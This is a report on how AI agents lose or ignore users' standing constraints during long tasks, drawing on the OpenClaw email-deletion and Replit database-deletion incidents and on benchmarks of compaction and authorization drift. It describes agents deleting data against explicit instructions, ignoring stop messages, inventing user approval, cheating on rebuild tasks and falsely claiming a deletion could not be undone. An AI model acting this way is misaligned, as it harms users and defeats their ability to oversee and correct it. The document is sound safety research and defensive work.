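# Keeping User Constraints in Force While an AI Agent Works

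## Standing constraints and where an agent keeps them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. The tools are programs that do things like search a mailbox, delete a file, or run a command. Users tell the agent what they want ("clear out my inbox") and often add a limit on how it may do it ("but don't delete anything until I approve"). A limit that applies to the whole task, not just the next step, is a standing constraint. Some papers call this a "side constraint" or "governance constraint".

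A human assistant who is told "don't delete anything yet" will normally remember it an hour later, but an agent has the instruction only as text in the input its model reads before each step. On a long task, other software shortens and rewrites that input, which can remove the instruction. Even if the instruction remains, the model may violate it.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and manages its history. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for Claude Code. For an agent that sorts email it would run like this:

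1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before its next step. It contains the developer's general instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, any instruction files that the user keeps, and the conversation so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call: a structured request such as "delete message 212".
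3. The harness carries out the tool call. The model never touches the mailbox itself.
4. The harness appends the result to the context and sends the whole thing back to the model, which returns the loop to step 2.

A single user request can set off many rounds; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. Codex also resends the history with every request to the model, so the model has only what the latest request contains.

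The context grows with each round, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that it can handle in one call. When the history nears that maximum, the harness compacts it by replacing older context with something shorter, usually a summary written by a model. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the trigger as ℓ ≥ αL, where ℓ is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is the fraction of the limit at which compaction starts, about 0.8 in the main experiments. Histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens.

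Whether a constraint survives compaction depends on where it sits in the context. Claude Code includes the system prompt and the main project instruction file, CLAUDE.md, in full in every request. The conversation is not protected in this way, and Anthropic's documentation warns that compaction may not preserve specific instructions from early on. Anthropic also notes that rules tied to particular folders load into the message history, so compaction summarises them along with everything else there. Users naturally type constraints into the chat, which is part of the context that the harness rewrites. They cannot always check what survived. Codex now compacts through a service that returns part of the condensed history as an encrypted item, so users cannot read that part to see whether it still contains "don't delete anything".

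### What counts as a standing constraint

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as a user's requirement or preference that governs how a system carries out a task and continues to apply to later responses or actions in the session. By their test, removing a side constraint changes the range of acceptable behaviour but not the goal of the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to let Sarah know about a delay, and to show every draft before sending it from now on. Telling Sarah is the task, and showing drafts is the side constraint, which still applies to the next email.

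A constraint is in force from when the user states it until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. Users often leave it unclear when the scope ends. "Delete nothing until I approve" makes approval the end point, but doesn't specify how much one approval covers. Suppose the user looks over a list of ten newsletters and answers "yes, go ahead". This could end the constraint, or it could make an exception for those ten messages and leave the constraint in force for the rest of the mailbox. The second reading is safer and probably closer to what most people mean, though the wording doesn't settle it. A user who says only "keep going" has asked for more work but hasn't approved any deletion, so an agent that treats this as approval revokes the constraint on the user's behalf.

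Wang and colleagues sort constraints into five types, according to what each one binds.

| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do, including text that commits to an action | Draft emails, but let me send them myself |
| Information | What the agent may reveal, write down or pass to a tool | Keep my phone number out of files, notes and forms |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer or completes a task | Search the web before answering, even when the answer seems obvious |
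| Preference | Which of several equally good options the agent picks | Give measurements in metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

The categories overlap. The paper classifies a ban on opening anything in a confidential folder as an information constraint, though it could equally be an action constraint. Not every constraint calls for caution, either. One of the action examples is an instruction to run commands without asking for confirmation. An agent that forgets this instruction becomes tiresome, but forgetting an instruction to ask first can lead to irreversible damage, and most of the trouble so far has come from this second kind of lapse.

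### Two incidents

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, posted on X about losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant she had connected to her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting in bulk. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of messages. A screenshot of the chat shows Yue typing "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" over three minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands to trash old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

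Yue's own explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. This fits how the loop works, but it is her reconstruction, and she left part of it open. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but acknowledged that she might have missed something.

Compaction also does not explain why the deletions continued after the user sent the stop messages. The harness may have queued the messages while the loop ran (Anthropic documents a similar queue in its own harness), or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot is compatible with both explanations.

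The earlier case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent made by the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning no changes without his permission. The agent deleted the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies. SaaStr, the affected business, counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters in its account of the episode. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces Lemkin's posts day by day. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such platforms, and added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted.

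Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and violated explicit instructions. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a plausible account of its own behaviour whether or not the account is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he then recovered the data.

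It is better established that development and production shared one database, so commands the agent ran while building the application reached live business data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days with an automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback, and plans for a planning mode in which users can discuss a project with the agent without putting the code at risk. SaaStr welcomed these steps but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

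### Three separate failures

In both cases an agent did what its user had forbidden. Calling both disobedience would combine three faults that have different remedies.

An agent may break a constraint because the constraint is no longer in its context. This is a failure of retention, which means that the constraint did not survive compaction, and it is how Yue explains her own case. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, using an instruction close to hers. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the constraint. The agent was not disobeying in those 28 sessions, because it was following a summary that no longer contained the constraint. In one session that the paper reproduces, the summary replaced a request for suggestions with an unrestricted task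 of deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent carried out that task.

An agent can also violate a constraint that it has retained in plain words in its context. This is a failure of compliance, the term for whether the agent's actions respect the constraint. When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one failure it generated a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Lemkin's eleven warnings also suggest a failure of compliance, because a summary would have had to lose every one of them. But he had worked with the agent for more than a hundred hours by then, so compaction can't be ruled out as the cause without seeing the agent's context at the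 moment of deletion.

Neither fault deletes anything unless the harness carries out the agent's tool call. In the simulated mailbox it always did, because the researchers gave the delete tool no approval step, and Replit's system had no check between the agent and the live data. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) blames the database deletion on this third fault, the absence of any check outside the model. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, coins the term "Pretty Please policy enforcement" for rules that exist only as a request in a prompt, and argues that a database needs access controls the agent cannot bypass. That seems right for a database freeze, since software can enforce "no writes to production" without understanding the task, but it is less clear whether the argument extends to vaguer instructions.

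The lack of an outside check is also the only one of the three faults that was definitely present in both incidents. Whatever the context contained when Yue's agent started deleting, nothing between the model and the mailbox blocked the commands until she reached the machine.

### An email assistant with four constraints

Consider an assistant that can read, delete and send email from its user's work account and can pay for things with the user's card. The user asks it to work through a large backlog and adds four constraints:

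1. Delete nothing until I approve.
2. Never email anyone outside the company.
3. Spend no more than $100.
4. Don't commit me to anything in replies.

All four are action constraints in the scheme of Wang and colleagues, which counts text that commits to an action as a kind of action, but they behave differently over a long task. The ban on outside email is the simplest, since it has no built-in end and the agent can apply it to each message without knowing what came before. The deletion rule changes state whenever the user approves something, so the agent has to keep a record of approvals as well as the rule.

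The agent can enforce the spending limit only if it knows how much it has already spent. Suppose the limit is $100 and the agent has spent $80 when the context window fills. The summary keeps the limit word for word but leaves out the purchases. The constraint counts as fully retained, but the agent will check its next $60 order against the full $100 and overspend by $40.

The rule about commitments is difficult in a different way because no tool call corresponds to making a commitment. The assistant can break the rule by sending an ordinary reply to a colleague, using a permitted tool and a permitted address, if one sentence in the reply promises the figures by Tuesday.

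## How constraints drop out of context or stop being followed

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues tested Yue's explanation in a simulated mailbox of about 157,000 tokens, which the agent could not get through without compaction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summarising prompt, and a scripted user told the agent to continue, using a phrase such as "Keep going." None of the scripted messages approved a deletion.

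Deletions occurred in 0 of 100 sessions before compaction, 30 after it, and 13 after it when the constraint was restated. All three counts come from only 20 original sessions, which the researchers ran up to compaction and then continued five times each with different phrases. The zero therefore rests on 20 runs. But the two groups after compaction started from the same summaries and mailbox and differed only in whether the constraint was restated, so the fall from 30 to 13 is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions.

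The summaries kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Losing the constraint made a deletion much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. Counting lost constraints therefore overstates how often agents do harm, so it helps to measure their behaviour as well.

### How often summaries keep a constraint

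To measure how common this loss is, the same researchers built an evaluation suite called ConPact. They wrote 15 constraints, three for each of their five types, and inserted each one into 50 long histories from each of three sources. The sources were ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, sessions of a tool-using agent, and long research tasks. Most histories ran to about 100,000 tokens. In the standard setup, the constraint appeared once, in the first user message. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint as an instruction. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched.

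Average retention was 17%, but the methods had little in common. Two mechanical methods, keeping only the last five turns and deleting individual words that a small model rated unimportant, preserved almost no constraints. Summaries by open-weight models kept about 9% of constraints, and summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%. Retention also depended on the prompt. Anthropic's published prompt is a general request for whatever would help the work continue, while the prompt OpenClaw uses has a heading for constraints and preferences.

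| Compaction method | Agent sessions | Research tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini was tested on longer histories (220,000 tokens) and fewer cases, so its rows are not strictly comparable with the others. The chat column is also a harsh test because each of the shorter chat histories joins about 128 separate conversations, which puts many other requests between the constraint and the summary. Few real sessions look like that, though some people keep one chat window open for everything.

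An inserted constraint might also be easier to lose because it is unrelated to the surrounding work. To check this, the researchers collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests and bug reports for software projects), and the sessions in which coding agents resolved those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping the last five turns still preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated the constraint while they worked. The test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

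Retention reached about 90% with 10,000-token histories from the agent sessions, but fell substantially as the histories grew. Summaries barely grow with the history they replace. One summariser wrote an average of 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000, so the summary of a long session has to fit a constraint and far more other material into about the same space.

Retention was also higher for constraints that appeared later. For gpt-oss-120b with the constraints heading, it was 36% for a constraint at the start of an agent session, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the compaction prompt, which the harness adds after the history. Halving the history raised retention to 59% at the start but hardly changed it at the end, which supports their explanation. Users tend to set limits at the start of a task, where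 retention is lowest.

Firmer wording helped somewhat. With the general prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints in agent sessions. The rate rose to 18.5% when the constraint opened with "For the rest of this session", to 22.0% when it was called an important constraint, and to 24.1% with both. Repeating a constraint across the conversation also helped, mostly in the first ten repetitions. Summaries were worst at keeping process constraints, such as "search the web before answering". They tended to keep preferences best, but even the best open-weight summariser kept only 36% of them.

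Explicitly telling the summariser to preserve every constraint the user had set raised retention on the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Both results were still far short of the 90% reached by extracting constraints into a separate list.

### Measuring the effect on behaviour

Retention describes only the text, so to see whether behaviour changed, Wang and colleagues asked a model what it would do next and offered two options, one of which broke the constraint. For example, when the constraint is to show drafts before sending, the user asks the agent to email Sarah, and the model chooses between showing the draft and sending it without showing it first.

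A model choosing between two options will often pick the compliant one by luck or habit, so the raw rate of compliance says little. Effective retention (ER) corrects for this:

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Each c is a rate of compliant answers:

- c_comp is the rate after compaction, when the history contained the constraint beforehand.
- c_full is the rate with the whole history and no constraint in it, which shows what the model would do anyway.
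- c_ub is the rate when the researchers add the constraint after the summary, right before the question. This is the upper bound.

An ER of 1 means that compaction did not reduce compliance, and an ER of 0 means that compliance after compaction was no higher than it would have been without the constraint. For gpt-oss-120b with the general prompt on agent sessions, compliance was 58.5% after compaction, 46.1% without the constraint, and 98.3% with the constraint and no compaction. The ER is therefore (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2, or 23.8%. This is much lower than the 58.5% compliance rate because the model often complied even without the constraint.

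Small ER values should be interpreted cautiously because the baseline uses the full history while the compacted condition uses a short text, and this difference alone can shift the answers by a few points. The word-deleting method kept none of the constraints in agent sessions and still scored 7.5%.

The same measurements show that a constraint can lose much of its effect even when the history isn't compacted. When gpt-oss-120b read the full history with the constraint in its first message, it complied 65.1% of the time. Substituting that rate for c_comp gives 36%, so the model lost nearly two-thirds of the constraint's possible effect before any compaction. Qwen3 complied 45.7% of the time with the constraint in the full history, compared with 44.5% with no constraint at all. Its compliance was higher after compaction, at 59.8%, even though the summary usually omitted the constraint.

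Multiple-choice answers might not predict what an agent does with real tools, so for six of the constraints the researchers let gpt-oss-120b write its own reply or tool call. The model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history, 31.8% after compaction, and 99.7% when the constraint was added after the summary. In this more realistic test, compaction caused most of the loss in compliance, lowering it nearly to the 27.8% measured with no constraint at all.

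### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) used a benchmark called ConstraintRot to study how losing a rule leads an agent to break it. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work follows, and then a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so counting violations does not depend on a model's judgment. Chen tested seven models from seven developers on nine tasks under seven conditions, three times each, for 1,323 episodes in total.

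When the rule was in the full context, no model broke it in any episode. After a single compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it in 19% and GPT-5.4-mini in 41%. Agents that never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

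DeepSeek's 59% is higher than its 37% rate without any rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make things worse than having no rule by presenting the forbidden action as a normal pending task. That is plausible, but the gap is about six episodes out of 27.

Chen then split the episodes by whether the summary had kept the rule, as judged by another model. Agents violated the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it, close to the 37% in the inbox experiment. These episodes cover five of the models and include some in which text was planted to push the rule out of the summary, so they mix accidental loss with attacks. In a cleaner test on GLM-5.1 alone, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of episodes, and putting the rule back into the same summary brought the rate to zero.

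This still leaves open whether some models are better at following rules or only better at writing summaries. To separate these abilities, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 episodes for each pairing. The figures are violation rates.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
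| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so its apparent reliability came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which slightly overstates the result. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so the agent also matters once the rule is gone. A harness that uses a cheap model to write summaries can therefore lead an expensive model to break rules it would otherwise follow.

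The kind of rule mattered even more than the model. Five of the nine tasks used rules that an organisation might set for its own reasons, and compaction raised the violation rate for these by 50 percentage points. The other four used general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and the rate rose by only 6 points. Models learn the general norms in training and tend to refuse requests that violate them, with or without a written rule, but they don't learn in training that a particular company allows no outside email.

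Two of the email assistant's four constraints are nearly identical to tasks in ConstraintRot, where compaction raised violations of the ban on outside email by 62 points and of a $100 spending limit by 43 points. Approval rules such as "delete nothing until I approve" presumably belong in the same group, because deleting old newsletters is generally harmless and is wrong only because the user said to wait.

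The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule appears. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, but did not raise it when the same rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

ConstraintRot probably overstates how often a typical product would lose or violate rules after one compaction, because Chen deliberately set a tight limit on summary length. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

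### Repeated compaction and newer models

A long task may go through compaction many times. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary stays lost unless the user or the harness supplies it again. In a separate test, Chen found that violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the same build-up with stronger models and real long tasks. Their agents had to rebuild a program from a copy they could run but not read, under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or deriving from the original. The rules appeared once, in the first message. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three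 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. How often each model compacted may explain part of the gap, since later summaries lose more. But Claude never omitted all three rules from a summary, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 80% of its summaries.

The loss barely showed in task scores, the results developers usually watch. For the two models with the longest context windows, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to those scores. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread the files it has written if it loses track of its progress, but the rules exist only in the conversation. They suspect that a model writing a summary favours the information it needs to continue the task, and prohibitions aren't needed for that.

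However, the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in context, so lost rules do not explain it. The researchers say the cheating may instead have led to the rules being lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to restate them in its summary.

They also looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code, from a public dataset. Of 269 constraints users had given before a compaction, the next summary kept 81%, or about 75% according to a second judge. This is far higher than ConPact's 17%, and these sessions are the best available evidence on ordinary use.

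The two numbers count different things. The largest category in the coding sessions was product requirements, which Wang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the task, and summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. At each compaction, summaries in real sessions therefore kept a little under two-thirds of the constraints that matter here. That is well above the laboratory average, but still too low to justify trusting an agent with an inbox.

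### Constraints that are still in context

Keeping the whole history would prevent constraints from being lost, but a model can still fail to follow them, as gpt-oss-120b did when it had a complete history with the constraint at the top. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this failure with a more capable model. Its benchmark has 103 scenarios in which a user sets a safety constraint, talks about other things, and later returns to the original task. The history is either short or long, and the user may or may not restate the constraint on returning, but the original constraint always remains in the history.

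GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the history was short or the user restated the constraint. When the history was long and the user did not restate the constraint, the rate rose to 12.4%. Four other large models had rates between 8.9% and 9.7% in that condition. The long histories held only about 6,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what these models can read, but they contained between 56 and 160 turns. The number of turns, or the change of subject, may therefore matter more than the amount of text.

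A small rate per task adds up. Suppose the chance of a violation never falls below ε at any opportunity, given that none has happened yet. Then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)^n

This holds even if the opportunities are not independent. If ε is 1%, the rate for GPT-5.5 with a restated constraint, the chance of at least one violation exceeds 50% after 69 opportunities. If ε is 12.4%, it exceeds 50% after six. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because a benchmark contains far more temptations to violate a constraint than an ordinary week of email. But they show why a low failure rate on single tasks is only limited reassurance to someone who leaves an agent running for months.

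A model may also be able to repeat a rule that it isn't following, so asking an agent whether it remembers the rule is a weak check. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) therefore scores recall of a constraint and compliance with it separately over long conversations.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Prohibitions may fade faster than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared the two by having twelve models work through a scripted debugging session. At turn 2, the models read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked the reply against all eight rules. The study included 4,416 trials.

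The clearest result came from Mistral Large 3, which avoided bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. Gamage points out that this is a risk for anyone monitoring an agent, because the agent can keep following rules that leave a visible mark, such as a required label, after it has stopped following a prohibition.

Gamage's proposed explanation is that attention to the policy file weakens as the context grows. A prohibition has to overcome the model's habit in every reply, so it fails once the file's influence becomes too weak. The model's earlier replies reinforce a requirement, however, because each contains an example of the required text.

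The requirements may survive purely because the model copies its past replies. The prohibition may fail for the same reason, since one reply with bullet points makes another more likely. Gamage acknowledges that the study's design cannot separate this explanation from the attention account. The study's control also complicates the attention account. In the two models tested with it, neutral filler of similar length produced 38% and 0% of the effect of realistic tool descriptions, so length alone did not explain most of it.

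The evidence for the general claim about prohibitions is also limited. Only four of the twelve models have results for individual rules. In those four, most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, which are a natural format for a long incident report. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the bans on first-person pronouns and the word "however" stayed high.

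Models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 put a required tag at the end of its replies less than half the time at every depth. Gemma 4 broke only two rules in 363 trials, and nobody has established why it broke so few.

All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage did not test whether a rule like "never reveal a password" would fade in the same way. ConstraintRot gives some reason to doubt that it would, since models follow general safety norms even without a written rule. The models Gamage tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old by late 2026. Gamage's study does show that an agent can follow one instruction and break another from the same file in a single reply. It recommends repeating prohibitions before the conversation reaches a model-specific number of turns, which Gamage calls the Safe Turn Depth.

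Newer models still often fail to follow several constraints at once. In *ComplexIF* (November 2026), a benchmark in which users spread constraints over several turns of a conversation, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check. The average was 25.1%. *ComplexIF* tests instruction-following, not safety, but an agent with a page of house rules faces the same difficulty.

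### Overstepping when the history is short

Agents also exceed their instructions on short tasks, so length and compaction are not the only causes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents on tasks with a five-minute time limit. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions go beyond what the user authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also posts the user's private code on the forum from the user's account.

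This is the most up-to-date of the large comparisons, although stronger models have since appeared. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. A separate model judged whether each run had overstepped, and a person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its judgments agreed with it on 97.

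Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, yet 19.1% of all completed runs included an unauthorised action. Overall, the rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Developers have worked hard to make agents resist attacks, but that work does not seem to help agents stay within their authority during ordinary tasks.

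Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking causes restraint, because agents may ask more readily when the boundary is obvious. The simulated user also refused any unauthorised action an agent proposed, which a distracted human might not do.

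A second benchmark produced much higher figures. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each offer a legitimate route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact details it needs but could also search a manager's mailbox for more background. They tested 13 models over 25,207 runs. The models that completed at least 90% of their tasks took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57%. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcuts were rarely necessary.

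These rates come from a stress test, as Cao and colleagues say. They admitted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden step, which filters out situations that agents handle well. Half of the trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later recorded the highest rate. Many of the boundaries are also professional norms that the user never stated, and a reasonable person might disagree about some of them. In a human check of 20 tasks, the legitimate route was feasible in only 70%. The 19.2% is the better guide to how often agents exceed what their users asked for, though it too comes from tasks modelled on known failures.

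The models that look least careful in such tests are often the most capable. A low rate of overstepping can mislead, because an agent that does little has few chances to do something forbidden. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of Cao and colleagues' runs, but it completed just 27% of its tasks.

Developers want agents that keep going, but persistence can lead an agent to break a constraint. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents long tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule, so the right response was to stop before finishing. Across four models, making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything, or expressed trust in the agent. It returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the reasons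 behind each action before allowing the next, which is the kind of supervision people use agents to avoid.

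## Pinning constraints and repeating them in context

An agent cannot follow a constraint that is missing from its context, so the obvious remedy is to keep the constraint there throughout the task. Developers and users can do this in several ways, most of which add almost no overhead. The methods differ in who can use them and which constraints they fail to cover. None of them enforces a constraint, so the model can still break a rule that is in its context.

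### The system message

Harnesses generally leave the system message intact when they compact a conversation, which makes it the safest place in the context for a rule. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations of rules placed there. Chen also tested two other channels besides the user's own instructions, and violations rose by 45 percentage points for a rule in the agent's stored memory and by 33 points for a rule returned by a tool.

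Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, replayed recorded agent sessions through the context managers of two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. In each framework, one manager handled rules both in the system message and in the ordinary history. It kept every rule in the system message however crowded the context became, but it kept none of the rules in the history once the crowding was severe.

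Usually only the product's developer can use this protection, because the developer writes the system message. Some products let users add to it, as Claude Code does with a launch option that appends text. Either way, whoever writes the rule has to know it before the session starts. The email assistant's ban on outside email suits the system message because the ban never changes. A rule like "Delete nothing until I approve" is a poor fit, since a fixed message would still forbid deletions after the user had approved them.

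### Instruction files

Users who cannot edit the system message can often write an instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of each session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md and can also read AGENTS.md, a file that other coding agents use. A project's file is normally stored with its code, so the whole team shares it. Users can also keep a personal file, and an organisation can install one that its members cannot exclude through their settings.

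Whether such a file survives compaction depends on how it entered the context. Anthropic documents the following behaviour for Claude Code.

| Content | What Claude Code does at compaction |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder, and rules that apply to all files | Reloads them |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, and rules tied to particular files | Summarises them with the conversation |
| Skills (instructions for one kind of task) that the agent has used | Reloads them, but cuts long ones short and drops the oldest if they exceed a total budget |
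| Files the agent has read or edited | Rereads up to five, choosing the most recently modified; for any over 5,000 tokens it restores only the path |
| Messages in the chat | Summarises them |

A company policy that the agent only opened as a document is poorly protected, because nobody edits it during a task and it tends to lose its place in context to files the agent has just changed. Skills carry a different risk because Claude Code keeps the start of a long one, so a prohibition on the last line is dropped first. Anthropic advises users to put important instructions near the top and to move any rule that must persist into the top-level CLAUDE.md.

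One instruction file can also prevent another from loading. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or private CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. A user who creates a CLAUDE.local.md to add one personal constraint can therefore stop the agent from loading the team's AGENTS.md, unless they change a setting so that it reads both.

OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email, has a more selective mechanism. A change to its code, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable (#34556)*, lets users choose which sections of AGENTS.md the harness reinserts after compaction. The example lists "Session Startup" and "Red Lines". A user could put "delete nothing until I approve" under "Red Lines". An empty list turns the feature off.

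These files only guide the model. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, because the model follows longer files less reliably. If a user's personal rule conflicts with a project rule, Claude may follow either one, even if the personal rule is stricter. The files also don't help preserve a constraint that a user types into the chat unless someone copies it into one. Claude Code can save notes from a user's corrections automatically, but the model selects which ones to save.

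### Changing what compaction keeps

A harness developer can instead try to protect constraints in the conversation itself. The easiest way is to tell the summariser to include them. OpenClaw's prompt does this with its constraints heading, but it allows the summariser to write "(none)" there. It also requires exact wording only for file paths, function names and error messages, so a summariser can follow the prompt and still rephrase the user's constraints.

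In the tests by Wang and colleagues, explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every constraint still left retention on chat histories below 40%, and it had a limited effect on behaviour. In the two-option test, the request raised compliance from 54.6% to 65.5% with summaries by gpt-oss-120b and from 56.2% to 71.2% with summaries by Qwen3. Compliance was clearly higher, at 93.6% and 95.1%, when the researchers placed the constraint after the summary so that it didn't depend on the summariser.

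Users can sometimes give the same instruction by hand. In Claude Code, a user can run the compact command before the context window fills and include a note to keep a particular constraint. The user has to notice in time that the window is filling, which is unlikely when the agent is working unattended.

A summary can also weaken a constraint. Santos-Grueiro calls this "aliasing" and proposes a strict test, under which a paraphrase preserves a rule only if it allows and forbids the same actions as the original. "The user wants to be consulted about deletions" fails this test as a summary of "delete nothing until I approve", because an agent could consult the user, get no answer and go ahead with the deletion.

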